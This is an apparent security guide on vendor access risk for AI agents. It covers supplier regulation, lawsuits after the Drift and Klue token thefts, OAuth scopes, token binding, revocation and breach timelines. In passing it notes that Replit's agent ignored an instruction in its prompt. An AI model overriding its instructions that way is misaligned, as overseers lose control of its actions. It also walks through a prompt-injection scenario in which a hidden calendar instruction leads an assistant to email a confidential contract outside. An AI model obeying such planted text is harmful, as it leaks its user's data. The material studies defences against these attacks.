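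DORA also lets supervisors, as a last resort, make financial companies suspend or end their use of a supplier that the supervisors have designated as critical to the financial sector (official text on EUR-Lex). This power is aimed at the largest technology companies, and few AI startups are likely to be designated.

The New York Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires banks, insurers and other companies that the department licenses to have written policies for assessing suppliers that can reach their confidential information. The companies must set minimum security practices for these suppliers and reassess each one periodically according to its risk. The policies must include guidelines on the supplier's access controls and encryption, the notice it gives after an incident, and its promises about its own security. The companies must update their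 overall risk assessment at least once a year, and whenever a change in business or technology materially alters the risk. Giving an agent permission to send email could well be such a change.

The companies must notify the regulator within 72 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred, even at a supplier. An incident is reportable if, for example, it is reasonably likely to materially harm the company's normal operations. A supplier that waits a month to disclose an incident can delay that determination by a month. Companies with fewer than 20 employees are exempt from several parts of the regulation, but not from its supplier rules or the duty to notify. Each year, the chief executive or an equivalent must sign either a statement that the company materially complied or an admission that it didn't.

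### Lawsuits after the Salesforce thefts

Many of the people whose data the attackers took had never dealt with Salesforce or Salesloft, and their lawyers have sued several of the companies involved. By September 2025, 23 plaintiffs had filed 14 suits against Salesforce, and some of the suits also named customers such as TransUnion, Allianz Life and Workday, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025). The plaintiffs argue that Salesforce should have secured its platform better, but Salesforce has repeatedly said that nobody breached its own defenses.

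Some of these suits concern Drift, but many arose from separate attacks that year in which criminals deceived employees. In December 2025, the federal panel that can combine similar cases refused to combine the Salesforce suits, except those against TransUnion. Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) reports that the panel found the complaints described separate attacks and that most "do not mention Salesforce".

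A judge in Northern California combined 13 of the suits the following month, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). On May 22, 2026, Salesforce asked the court to dismiss the case, and the docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) lists a hearing for October 29. To decide a request to dismiss, the court considers whether the complaint describes a valid legal claim, not whether Salesforce did anything wrong.

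Two passengers dropped their suit against Air France, a Salesforce customer (Bloomberg Law, *Air France Customers Drop Lawsuit Over Salesforce Data Breach*, 2025). Other plaintiffs dropped five suits against Christian Dior, also a Salesforce customer (Bloomberg Law, *Christian Dior Escapes Class Suits Over Salesforce Data Breach*, 2025). The plaintiffs withdrew voluntarily, so these cases don't establish that a company is free of responsibility for its vendor.

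Salesloft and AppFolio, which makes real estate software, face a suit in a federal court in Georgia. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports that the suit concerns more than 72,000 people who had done business with AppFolio's customers. A tenant, for example, might have dealt with a property manager who used AppFolio, which in turn used Salesloft. That tenant would have no contract with either software company and would need another legal basis for a claim.

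American courts have let similar claims go forward. In October 2024, a California judge found it plausible that Accellion, which sold file transfer software, owed a duty of care to people whose data its customers had handled (Inside Class Actions, *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed*, 2024). A year later, a Montana judge allowed negligence claims against Snowflake by parents and students from Los Angeles, whose school district was among at least 165 organizations that lost data (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs*, 2025).

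Proving a loss is harder. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that the plaintiffs may pursue only nominal damages as a class, a very small sum that recognizes a wrong without compensating for a loss. In April 2026 a federal court in Georgia dismissed an unrelated suit over a breach at an operator of cryptocurrency machines. The attacker had obtained names and driver's license numbers, and the operator allegedly took more than a year to start telling people. Orrick's *Court rules ‘speculative’ identity theft risk insufficient for standing in data breach* (2026) reports that the court still considered the risk of identity theft too speculative to support a claim. People who lost only business contact details through Drift could have the same difficulty. A company that spent money on an investigation has a more concrete loss, but its contract may limit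 what it can recover.

### Paperwork and bargaining power

Many security professionals complain that vendor assessments produce more paperwork than security. The Klue breach gives some support to that complaint. FINRA's list of victims includes several security companies and OneTrust, which sells software for assessing vendors. These companies presumably know how to examine a supplier, yet they connected one with a forgotten four-year-old credential. The list doesn't show what they asked Klue, so the fault may lie with their questions or with vendor assessment itself.

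Questionnaires also take time away from other work. If a company sends 200 questions to each of 80 suppliers, someone has to read 16,000 answers when they could be removing old access grants. The vendor's staff receive similar forms from every customer and will start copying answers from the last one.

The objection is strongest against long forms that go to every supplier and ask mainly about policies. A short assessment can still change a decision. In the example of the sales assistant, the security team turned off sending because of one answer and got an old credential deleted because of another. Written answers also have some legal value, since a customer may be able to end a contract if the vendor lied. A company with little time should focus its questions on vendors that will hold standing access and skip suppliers that will have no access to its systems.

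A small buyer, such as a company with 12 employees, cannot negotiate with Microsoft or Salesforce and will normally have to accept their standard terms. Even regulated financial companies may have trouble getting the contract terms the law requires them to have. Someone asked ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, whether suppliers may charge financial companies "merely for signing" a contract that meets DORA's requirements. ESMA rejected the question without answering it.

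A small buyer may get better terms from an AI startup that needs customers, although the startup will be less able to pay if something goes wrong. The buyer can also ask for terms the vendor has already accepted elsewhere. A vendor that sells to European banks should already have a DORA contract with supplier and incident clauses, which it can offer to a smaller customer with little extra work. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can still connect fewer accounts or choose a product that needs less access.

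## How narrowly can an AI agent's access be limited?

A buyer that can't change a vendor's contract can still restrict what the product reaches, because the platform it connects to enforces many of the limits. Most of these limits predate AI agents. They can stop a thief from using a copied token, but they do much less to stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its work. Researchers have begun to design controls for such misuse.

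### Who may approve an application

By default, Google lets employees sign in to any outside application with a work account, and the application can request their data from any service that an administrator hasn't restricted. An administrator can limit what employees share with unknown applications to their name, email address and picture, or block them from signing in to those applications. Employees can then request access to an application, and the administrator's decision applies to everyone in their part of the company.

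The administrator can also list the scopes each application may request. Suppose the administrator approves Marta's meeting assistant for her calendar only. If the vendor asks for access to her mail a month later, Google blocks the request even if she tries to approve it.

Microsoft's defaults are stricter. According to Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, employees can't let most outside applications read their mail, calendars, chats or online meetings, or all the files they can open. On Microsoft's platform, Marta would have needed an administrator's approval even for the first version of her assistant, which read only the calendar.

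Microsoft introduced these restrictions in stages. *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) gives June 2026 as the start date for contacts and tasks and says that applications employees had already approved would keep working. A company that relies on the defaults may therefore still have grants that the current defaults would block. Neither Microsoft's list nor the June additions include Mail.Send, the permission to send mail as the user, so an employee could apparently still approve an application that requests it.

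Administrator approval could have stopped the sign-up that exposed Vercel, but it does not protect a company when tokens are stolen from a vendor it has approved, as happened to Drift's customers.

### Every file in Drive, or only some

The next limit is the scope. Suppose Marta's assistant uses Google Drive only to save its notes from each meeting as a Google document. The vendor could request either of two scopes.

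With the full Drive scope, the assistant can do nearly everything Marta can do in Drive. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* lists seeing, downloading and deleting her files, sharing them with others and removing people's access. With the per-file scope, drive.file, the assistant can view and change only files that she creates or opens with it. If Marta can open 8,000 files, and 150 of them are meeting notes the assistant created, someone who steals its token can reach all 8,000 with the full scope but only the 150 notes with drive.file. Those notes may be among her more sensitive files, but the thief can't delete or share anything else in her Drive.

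The assistant still has all the access it needs. If Marta wants it to consult last year's proposal, she can choose that one file in a window Google provides. A product that searches everything a company has written can't work this way, because nobody can pick the relevant files in advance.

The vendor chooses which scope to request. Google's reviewers press developers to take the narrower one, and an application that uses only drive.file avoids an additional security assessment. Some vendors still request full Drive access. In the forum post *Support Google Drive Integration Using Restricted drive.file OAuth Scope*, a customer of Asana, which makes project management software, wrote that their organization blocks any application that requests full access, so they could not use Asana's Drive connection unless Asana requested a narrower scope.

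If an application requests access to both mail and calendar, a user can grant calendar access and refuse mail access, according to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*.

Mail scopes allow similar distinctions. An application with the scope gmail.send can send messages but not read any, while one with gmail.readonly can read all the mail in an account but not send any. A thief who stole a gmail.send token could write to Marta's customers in her name but couldn't search her mailbox for passwords. However, Google has no scope that lets an application write drafts without also letting it send them. An employer who wants the agent to write messages and a person to send them therefore has to rely on the vendor's software to stop the agent from sending.

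### Separate accounts and shorter-lived tokens

An employer can also give the agent its own account instead of connecting it to Marta's. That account sees only the calendars and folders that people share with it, and the platform logs the agent's actions under its own name. The employer may have to pay for another license, and somebody has to share each new folder. People who tire of this may share the top folder, which gives the agent almost as much access as it would have through Marta's account.

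Short token lifetimes offer limited protection. An access token that expires after an hour can still give a thief enough time to steal data, since the main export from Cloudflare's Salesforce account took less than four minutes. A thief who also has the refresh token and the client secret can obtain new access tokens after the first one expires.

A time limit on the whole grant would do more, because it would end connections that nobody uses. The security company Zscaler stopped using Drift in July 2025 for unrelated reasons but planned to keep its token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The attacker took Zscaler's customer data during that period, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

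### How Okta blocked a stolen Drift token

Okta had also connected Drift to Salesforce. When it learned of the thefts, it searched its logs and found that someone had tried to use a compromised Drift token to access its Salesforce data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says the attempts failed mainly because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from listed internet addresses, and the attempts came from an unlisted address.

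To accept connections only from an AI vendor's own servers, a customer needs the vendor to publish its servers' IP addresses and the platform to let customers enforce a list of them, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). Drift and Gainsight had both published their addresses before the attacks, and Salesforce supports the restriction, but Okta found that many other software providers don't. David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that setting up the restrictions can take days or weeks of testing.

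Okta's case is good evidence that a list of allowed addresses can stop a stolen token, because an attacker tried to use one there and failed. Okta is the only source for the details and sells related products, but the attempts matched the addresses and other signs that Google had published. Zscaler, which had no such limits, lost data to the same attacker.

The case doesn't show that the list would have stopped a determined attacker. Bradbury described a "short burst of attempts" and suspected that a single program had hit all the customers at once. An attacker with hundreds of other tokens had little reason to spend time on Okta. The attacker had also been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have been able to send requests from there through addresses that Okta allowed, though nobody has reported an attempt. At Klue, the attacker ran code inside the service that connected to customers'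 Salesforce accounts, so that code could have queried Salesforce from Klue's usual addresses. One success also isn't enough to estimate how many of the 700 or more organizations exposed through Drift could have protected themselves this way.

An address list is even weaker if the vendor uses an integration platform that makes the requests itself, because the requests come from the platform's addresses even when a thief with the vendor's API key triggers them.

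### Tokens that need a matching key

A sender-constrained token works only for a holder who can also prove possession of a private key. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a 2023 OAuth extension, is one way to constrain a token.

If Marta's vendor used DPoP, its server would first create a private key and a matching public key. When it asked the platform for a token, it would sign a short message with the private key, and the platform would tie the token to the public key. Each later request would include the token and a newly signed message containing the request's address and time. The platform would check the signature before returning any data. Someone who copied the token but not the private key couldn't sign these messages, which is why WorkOS calls such a token "inert".

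Mutual TLS also ties the token to a private key, but the vendor's server proves that it holds the key earlier, when it opens the encrypted connection. The platform accepts the token only over a connection that uses that key.

Either method defeats a thief who finds a token in a database copy, a log or a support ticket. But if the vendor keeps the private key in a file beside the tokens, an intruder can copy both. A vendor can prevent this by keeping the key in a hardware module that signs messages but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the server can still have the module sign requests and can take data that way, but only until the vendor removes the intruder. After that, any copied tokens are useless. This would have helped Drift's customers greatly, because the attacker could use their tokens from other machines.

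### Naming the agent and hiding its credentials

A sender-constrained token doesn't show whether Marta or her assistant decided on an action. With token exchange, another OAuth extension, the assistant can present Marta's token and its own credential to the server that issues tokens, and receive a new token that names Marta as the user and the assistant as the party acting for her. If the assistant passes part of the work to another agent, the next token can name that agent too, as Muruaga describes. The platform could use this information to let Marta delete a calendar but refuse the same request from her assistant.

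The new token can also be narrower and shorter-lived than Marta's, so a thief who copies it can do less with it. But it may still be a bearer token, and an intruder who holds both Marta's token and the agent's credential can request as many exchanges as the agent could. Muruaga also points out that the standard records the chain of agents but doesn't reduce their permissions at each step, so someone has to set that up separately.

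A credential vault stores secrets apart from the programs that use them. In the strictest design, the vault never releases a token. The agent requests an action, and the vault adds the token and sends the request to the platform. This keeps tokens out of source code and environment variables, where an intruder might find them, and out of the prompt, so a stranger's hidden instruction can't get the model to reveal them. An intruder on the vendor's server can still make any request to the vault that the server could. If the vault serves many vendors, a break-in there can expose all their customers, much as happened at Composio.

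The table compares these controls against three ways of misusing a vendor's access.

| Control | A thief uses a copied token elsewhere | An intruder sends requests through the vendor's server | A hidden instruction misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed addresses | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| DPoP or mutual TLS | Blocks it unless the thief also has the key | No effect until the intruder leaves | No effect |
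| Token exchange | Can reduce what the token opens, and for how long | Little effect | Helps investigators see that the agent acted |
| Vault that never releases tokens | Leaves no token on the vendor's server to copy | No effect | Protects the token, not the data |
| Narrower scope | Less to steal | Less to steal | Less to misuse |

Only a narrower scope helps in every column, but with an agent it is hard to make the scope narrow enough.

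### Why a scope is a poor fit for an agent

Users approve a scope before they know which tasks they will give the agent, so the scope has to cover all of them. If Marta lets her agent email a customer on Monday, it can still send email on Tuesday, when she only wants five emails summarized.

An agent can start with few permissions and request more when a task requires them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports this, but MCP's *Authorization* (2026) has the application add each new scope, or permission, to those it has already requested. The agent's permissions therefore tend to grow, and the procedure has no step for removing earlier ones.

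Finer scopes solve only part of the problem. A bank could offer a permission to transfer up to $500, but that wouldn't be enough to enforce a request like the one Sharma and colleagues describe, in which a customer wants to pay "a quarter of my Citi balance" from a Chase account. Nobody knows the amount when the customer consents, and Chase can't check it without information from Citi. A newer OAuth extension lets an application request approval for an exact amount and recipient, but the user would then have to approve every step of a longer task separately.

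### Checking each action against the task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system that treats the user's request as the permission. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the request so the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy.

Each bank then works out for itself which request to expect. Its own language model translates the task into a short program, and ordinary software extracts the part that concerns that bank. The resulting rule at Chase permits one transfer of a quarter of the balance to the user's Citi account, and only if the balance is above $1,000.

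The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies that it is $1,200 and signs the reply, along with a description of what the number represents. The agent passes this to Chase with a request to transfer $300. Chase verifies Citi's signature, does the arithmetic and makes the transfer. If an attacker has gotten the agent to send $301, or to pay someone else, the request doesn't match and Chase asks the user. The agent keeps no general permission to transfer money afterward.

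The researchers tested PAuth on 100 simulated tasks in banking, office work, workplace chat, travel and shopping. They added 634 requests that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. On two agent systems, PAuth approved all 100 tasks and stopped all 634 of the added requests. The translation cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and each service involved has to run its own.

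The perfect score applies to tasks the researchers had reworded to be precise. With the original, vaguer wording, PAuth approved 71 of the 100 and sent the rest to the user. One of the vague tasks was to add a colleague to the "necessary" chat channels, which it didn't list. Once a model has translated a task correctly, the remaining checks are exact comparisons, so the test mainly shows that models can translate clear instructions. Marta's requests are often less clear. PAuth also can't predict text an agent composes, so an email written by her assistant would presumably need her approval even if she named the recipient.

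PAuth is designed for the possibility that an attacker fully controls the agent, which gives it an advantage over every control in the table except a narrow scope. An intruder on the vendor's server couldn't make the agent exceed the signed task. But the user must see and sign the task on a genuine screen. In a hosted product the vendor supplies that screen, so an intruder with enough control might be able to change what Marta signs. Each service also has to report its own data truthfully. Every service involved can read the task, so Chase would learn why the customer is making the payment as well as the amount.

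### Forbidding combinations of actions

Muruaga's system puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the model. The gateway records the kinds of action the agent has taken during a session, and an administrator lists combinations the company doesn't allow, so the system doesn't need to predict each request. If the agent has read a confidential file and then tries to email an outsider, the gateway blocks the email, even though the agent has permission for each action. The administrator can also list longer sequences, cap the number of risky actions and restrict the session to a task declared in advance.

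In the tests that forced a model to attempt an attack, the rules stopped all the data thefts but were less effective against other damage. The success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destructive actions, such as deleting files, and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries. In a second set of tests, 60.4 percent of the attacks that needed only one harmful action still worked, because there was no combination of actions for the rules to forbid.

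The data thefts stay blocked only if the list of combinations is complete. Muruaga offers a proof that no permitted series of actions can produce a forbidden result if, for each such result, the list contains at least one pair of actions that the result requires. This almost follows from the definition, so a company's safety depends on how well someone wrote the list. When Muruaga removed one pair in the second set of tests, the success rate of data theft rose from zero to 39.9 percent. The lists were short, with three to nine pairs for each kind of work.

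Across 949 test runs, the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, by 13.9 percentage points under the strict rules and by 8.6 points when the researcher simulated a person approving certain blocked actions. The checks took less than a millisecond. All the tasks were artificial, and Muruaga designed the most demanding attacks, so an outside team might find weaknesses that these tests missed.

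### A confidential contract and an outside address

Suppose Marta's AI assistant may read documents and send email, but her employer doesn't want confidential text to leave the company. She asks the assistant to email her a briefing before a call. It reads a draft contract for background. It also reads the calendar invitation, in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to email the contract to an outside address.

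Under OAuth alone, the theft succeeds if the model follows the attacker's instructions. PAuth would compare the email with Marta's request. She asked for a briefing to herself, so an email to the stranger wouldn't match, and the mail service would ask her about it. Muruaga's gateway would refuse the email because the assistant has already read a confidential document. This works only if someone has labeled the contract confidential or put it in a folder that the gateway treats as confidential.

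An attacker could instruct the assistant to copy the contract into a new document and send the copy to a colleague, whose own assistant then forwards it. The list might not include any pair of these actions, but a rule against the whole sequence would catch it. An attacker might also have the assistant save the text on Thursday and email it on Friday. Muruaga's system allows this if the two days count as separate sessions, because it keeps no record across sessions.

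The rule also blocks legitimate work. On Friday Marta wants to send the contract to the customer's lawyer, and the gateway blocks it for the same reason it stopped the thief. Under Muruaga's definition of a forbidden pair, the order of the two actions doesn't matter. If the assistant had emailed an outsider about parking that morning, it couldn't read the contract in the same session, even though no confidential text had been sent out.

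The employer could let Marta declare at the start of a session that the task involves both actions. But this lifts the rule for the whole session, and because the gateway checks the kind of action rather than the recipient, a hidden instruction could then send the contract to anyone. Asking Marta to approve the single message to the lawyer would be safer.

A company without either research system can get fairly close to the same protection by giving the assistant a separate account. The account can read the documents, but the company's mail system blocks its messages to outside addresses. Marta forwards the contract to the lawyer herself. The administrator also has to stop the account from sharing files with outsiders, and the vendor has to prevent leaks through images and links.

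### When a person has to approve

Both systems ask a person to decide when a rule can't. That works only if the person reads the request, and most of the developers in Anthropic's August study did not refuse a clearly dangerous command.

More requests probably make this worse. In PAuth's collection, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three actions and 26 needed at least five. A user who approved every action would have to check intermediate figures, such as a balance the bank had just returned. Sharma and colleagues argue that people who face a stream of such requests turn on automatic approval. Their paper doesn't measure this effect, but the developers' behavior is consistent with it.

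Approval also takes time. Suppose each of Marta's 400 colleagues has an assistant that takes 30 actions a day, and each approval takes ten seconds. The company would spend about 33 hours a day on approvals. If ordinary rules settled 29 of the 30 actions, it would spend a little over an hour. Delays may matter more than the time spent approving, because an assistant that works at six in the morning can't finish a task that needs Marta's consent until she wakes up.

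It therefore makes sense to reserve human approval for actions that are hard to undo or that send data out. Muruaga's gateway scores each action by how reversible it is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data is, and requires approval only above a threshold. Each approval works once and covers only the exact action and details the person saw. An attacker who obtains approval to email one person can't use it to email someone else.

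The approval check has to run outside the model, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt, as Replit's did. The person approving an email also needs to see its recipient and content. If the box shows only "Allow the assistant to send an email?", Marta can't tell whether the email is going to the lawyer or the thief.

### What platforms and MCP support in late 2026

Companies can already use the older controls, but which ones are available depends on the platform. Google and Microsoft offer administrator approval and a choice of scopes, and Salesforce can restrict connections by IP address. DPoP needs support from both the platform and the vendor, so a customer can't turn it on for a platform that accepts only bearer tokens. Okta offers it to developers who use its login services, and the social network Bluesky requires it for every authorized request, according to WorkOS.

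MCP's rules of July 28, 2026, which WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes as still current in September, make authorization optional. A server that supports it must accept only tokens issued for that server, so a thief who steals a calendar token can't use it to open the file store. The thief can still use it on the calendar, because the application sends it as an ordinary bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. WorkOS writes that MCP only recommends sender-constrained tokens, so whoever builds each connection decides whether to use them.

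Under the specification, applications should also request only the scopes they need. If a server doesn't name the scopes for a request, the application requests every scope on the server's published list, so how much access it requests depends on how short the server's developers kept that list. Programs that run on the user's own computer should instead take their credentials from the environment, possibly from the same kind of variables that exposed secrets at Vercel.

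Companies can now centrally manage their employees' access to MCP servers through an extension that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog describes as stable, so employees don't each have to approve every connection.

The core specification can't express a rule such as "read contracts and send mail, but never send a contract outside". A company that wants such a rule has to put its own gateway between the agent and its tools. Muruaga's code is public, and Sharma and colleagues built PAuth as an addition to MCP servers, but neither paper reports use by a real company. When the vendor hosts the agent, as Marta's does, the vendor also has to agree to send the agent's requests through the gateway. For platforms that don't support PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens and checks each request before passing it on. This intermediary would be another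 store of customers' tokens that an attacker could break into.

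## How quickly can access be withdrawn, and what remains afterwards?

Narrow scopes and address lists limit what a thief can do with a working token. Once a vendor has lost tokens, someone has to get the platform to stop accepting them, which is called revocation. This can take seconds, but in the breaches of 2025 and 2026 the longest delays came before revocation, while nobody knew the tokens were missing, and much of the work came afterwards.

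### How a platform cancels a token

Marta can end her meeting assistant's access through her Google account. Winser and Chun explain that her administrator can do the same through the company's admin console. The vendor can ask Google to revoke the vendor's tokens. Google can also revoke tokens on its own, as it did for Drift Email in August 2025.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a vendor can revoke a token. The vendor's server sends the platform the token and the vendor's credentials. The platform checks the credentials and confirms that it issued the token to the vendor's application, then invalidates the token. On a large platform, the invalidation may reach some servers slightly later than others.

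When a vendor cancels one token, the platform determines whether the vendor's other tokens keep working. Every platform that follows the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that it be able to cancel access tokens. A platform that can cancel both should, when it cancels a refresh token, also cancel the access tokens from the same grant. If the vendor asks to cancel only an access token, the platform may leave the refresh token working, and a thief with the refresh token and the client secret could then get a new access token.

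Some platforms look up each access token in a central record, so a cancellation takes effect at the next request. Others issue self-contained tokens, which carry their own permissions and expiry time. The server that holds the data can check such a token without contacting the server that issued it. This saves time, but the server may keep accepting the token after access has been cancelled. If Marta's administrator cancels a refresh token at 9:00, a self-contained access token issued at 8:59 with a one-hour lifetime could work until 9:59.

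The standard was meant for canceling tokens after a user logs out or uninstalls an application. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that it "does not intend to provide countermeasures against token theft". A platform sends the same success message whether it has canceled a valid token or received an invalid one. A vendor that submitted a garbled list of tokens would therefore get no warning, so vendors should test whether the real tokens still work.

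### Why deleting an account may not be enough

If Marta deletes her account with the vendor, Google doesn't know about it unless the vendor sends a revocation request. If the vendor only erases its own copy of the token, a thief's copy keeps working.

A vendor that deletes its application's registration with Google before revoking its tokens may lose the ability to revoke them, and each customer's administrator then has to remove the application instead. Composio (2026) found that Google refused to revoke some valid tokens when someone had deleted or disabled the registration, or when a Workspace administrator had approved the application for the company. Composio said that under 5 percent of its roughly 1.7 million connections couldn't be revoked, which could be as many as 85,000.

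Vercel told customers to replace their secrets before deleting a project or account. Deleting first might erase their only list of the secrets stored there.

On Google, an administrator should revoke the whole grant, not just the token known to be stolen. One user can have up to 100 live refresh tokens for the same application, according to Unified.to, which builds software connections. Even revoking the grant may leave part of a product available. Google's *Manage data access for admin-installed Marketplace apps* says employees can still use an add-on in Google Chat after an administrator revokes its data access, because opening it there requires no scopes. The developer then receives the employee's identity and profile. To stop this, the administrator has to uninstall the application and remove it from the list of applications that employees may install.

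Microsoft handles an application's consent separately from a user's sign-in sessions. The security firm Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advises administrators to revoke consent for suspicious applications and, for accounts with stolen tokens, to cancel the refresh tokens with the "Revoke Sign-In Sessions" function. Revoking sessions alone leaves the consent in place, so the application may get new tokens the next time the user signs in to it.

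For Salesforce, Larsen and colleagues recommended shortening session timeouts, in addition to revoking access, to limit how long a stolen session lasts. Salesforce can also cut off an application for all its customers at once. It did this with Drift, and ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce disabled Klue's integration on June 17, six days after the theft.

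### A list of grants and their owners

A company needs its own list of the access each vendor has across all platforms, because administrators can't cancel a grant that nobody remembers. Each platform lists only the applications connected to it, and one vendor may have a Google grant, a Salesforce user and a Slack key.

The entry for Marta's assistant might record that about 400 salespeople use it, that it can read their calendars and mail, and that an integration platform stores its tokens. It should also give the application's identifier on each platform and the steps for canceling every credential. When Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application, a company with such a list could have searched the list for it in minutes.

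Each entry also needs a named owner, such as a sales manager, who knows whether anyone still uses the product and what will stop working without it. Without an owner, an administrator who finds an old connection may leave it alone for fear of breaking something. Zscaler kept its unused Drift token active for a similar reason and lost customer data. Sophos says that Secureworks, a security company it owns, had removed Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

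An incomplete list can mislead the people responding to a breach. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was attacked through a compromised software package and at first judged that one of its automated GitHub jobs was unaffected. A later review found that the attacker had compromised that job too. The attack did not involve an AI vendor, but a company could overlook an AI vendor's key just as easily.

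### How long the stolen credentials worked

The table compares four breaches, using the vendors' own statements and the accounts of Google, Cloudflare and Datadog Security Labs.

| Vendor | Theft | Detection | Revocation | Customer notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 2025 | Date unknown; thief used tokens from August 8 | August 20 | Salesforce tokens on August 20; Drift Email tokens by August 28 | Public notice on August 20; Cloudflare told on August 23 |
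| Context.ai, 2026 | Date unknown, in March or earlier | Intrusion in March, day unknown; token theft on April 19 | Unknown | One customer in March; other affected users from April 19 |
| Composio, 2026 | May 21 | May 21, time unknown | Leaked connections at an unknown time; API keys on May 23 | May 21; warning about API keys on May 23 |
| Klue, 2026 | June 11 | June 12 | Salesforce access on June 12; all customers' credentials by June 13 | June 13 |

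Drift's Salesforce tokens were exposed for at least 12 days, counting from the first known use, and longer if the attacker had taken them earlier. The Drift Email tokens may have worked for up to 19 days after the attacker first used them on August 9. Context.ai's exposure window cannot be calculated because the company's statement, *Security Update* (2026), doesn't give the day of the theft or a date for revocation.

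Composio told customers to check a period starting at 1:05 a.m. Pacific time on May 21, and it reported revoking potentially compromised API keys at 6:50 a.m. on May 23. If the attacker took the keys at the start of that period, those in the exposed cache could have worked for about 54 hours, and other old keys for about 70. These are upper limits, because Composio also restricted keys to addresses that each customer had recently used, and it doesn't say when that took effect.

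Accounts of Klue's response differ slightly. Klue says it replaced its OAuth credentials on the morning of June 12. Datadog Security Labs says Klue removed Salesforce access that day and revoked all customers' credentials on June 13. The first malicious activity occurred at 12:56 UTC on June 11. If both accounts are right, the Salesforce tokens kept working for about a day after that, and tokens for other services could have kept working for up to two and a half days. According to FINRA, those services included Slack, Google Drive and Zoom.

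Salesloft and Klue both began revoking tokens on the day they learned of the problem, so faster revocation alone would have saved little time. Detecting the problem took longer, and vendors did not always do it themselves. Salesforce alerted Klue, and Context.ai learned from Vercel that tokens had been stolen. A general notice may leave a customer unsure whether it has lost anything. Recorded Future, a security company that used Klue, confirmed on June 17 that the theft had affected its Salesforce account.

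### Why an alert can come too late

The attacker's main export from Cloudflare's Salesforce account took three minutes and 22 seconds. Suppose an alert had appeared one minute after the export started, an analyst had opened the alert five minutes later, and canceling the token had taken another minute. The export would have finished more than three minutes before the token was canceled.

A limit on exports could slow a thief down, but it has to suit the connection. According to Datadog Security Labs, Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, and Klue's attacker requested one batch after another. Stealing the roughly 13.9 million records that one customer lost would have required at least 6,950 batches. With a limit of 50,000 records a day, the same theft would have taken about 278 days.

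Salesforce has its own limits on automated requests, but they must be high enough for customers with heavy legitimate use, and the attacker who targeted Cloudflare looked them up in advance. A limit based on what one product normally reads would be much tighter. It would reduce the loss but not prevent it, because the product's owner might have to raise it for the first synchronization, and even 50,000 support cases could contain many passwords.

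An alert at the attacker's first login, which came from an unfamiliar address, would have been more useful to Cloudflare because it would have arrived 21 hours before the first query that returned a large amount of data.

Failed requests are another warning sign. Datadog Security Labs found bursts of them in the Klue thefts, where the attacker's program requested tables that were too large, needed a filter or were off limits. An integration that runs the same queries every day should rarely fail this way. An AI agent is harder to monitor because its queries change with what employees ask. If it opens a new type of record, it may just be answering a new question, but a request from a new address is still suspicious.

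### Microsoft's July 2026 changes

In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced improvements to how Defender for Cloud Apps monitors applications connected to Salesforce. The product now receives Salesforce events in near real time and shows security teams which connected application was involved and which scopes it has. They also get new alerts when an application connects from a new address, reads a new type of record or uses a new part of Salesforce's interface.

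Microsoft also added a list of connected applications that flags those with powerful permissions and those unused for a long time, such as 90 days. Each application gets a risk score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as its permissions and behavior. A company can set a threshold that triggers an alert or another action.

The attackers connected to the Salesforce accounts of Cloudflare and of Klue's customers from new addresses, so the alert for new addresses might have flagged them at the first login. Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rate or number of false alarms. An intruder who works through the vendor's own servers would not trigger the address alert, and the flag for unused applications would not have revealed Klue's forgotten credential, because it was inside Klue.

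According to the announcement, the faster monitoring is for Salesforce customers who have Salesforce Shield: Event Monitoring, a paid addition. A Salesforce administrator also has to turn on data storage for the relevant events. Microsoft's release notes, which listed the features as a preview in June, say the events then arrive "within minutes". That is fast enough to catch an attacker who spends days exploring, but perhaps not a three-minute export. In March, before these changes, Miller (2026) judged in *Defender Helps Discover and Remediate OAuth Attacks* that the product could help identify such behavior but not prevent it outright.

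### What remains after revocation

Revoking access doesn't recover copied data, and any secrets in that data may remain usable until they are replaced. Cloudflare replaced the API tokens it found in its stolen support cases nine to twelve days after the export. Customers who had pasted another company's password into a case learned of the theft after 16 days. Those passwords could have worked throughout that time, even though the Drift token had stopped working long before the customers were told.

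A thief may also have used a token to open a session at another service. At Composio, the attacker used employees' Gmail tokens to get one-time login links. Canceling the Gmail token doesn't end a session opened with such a link. The company has to work out which services someone could log in to through the mailbox, then end any such sessions there.

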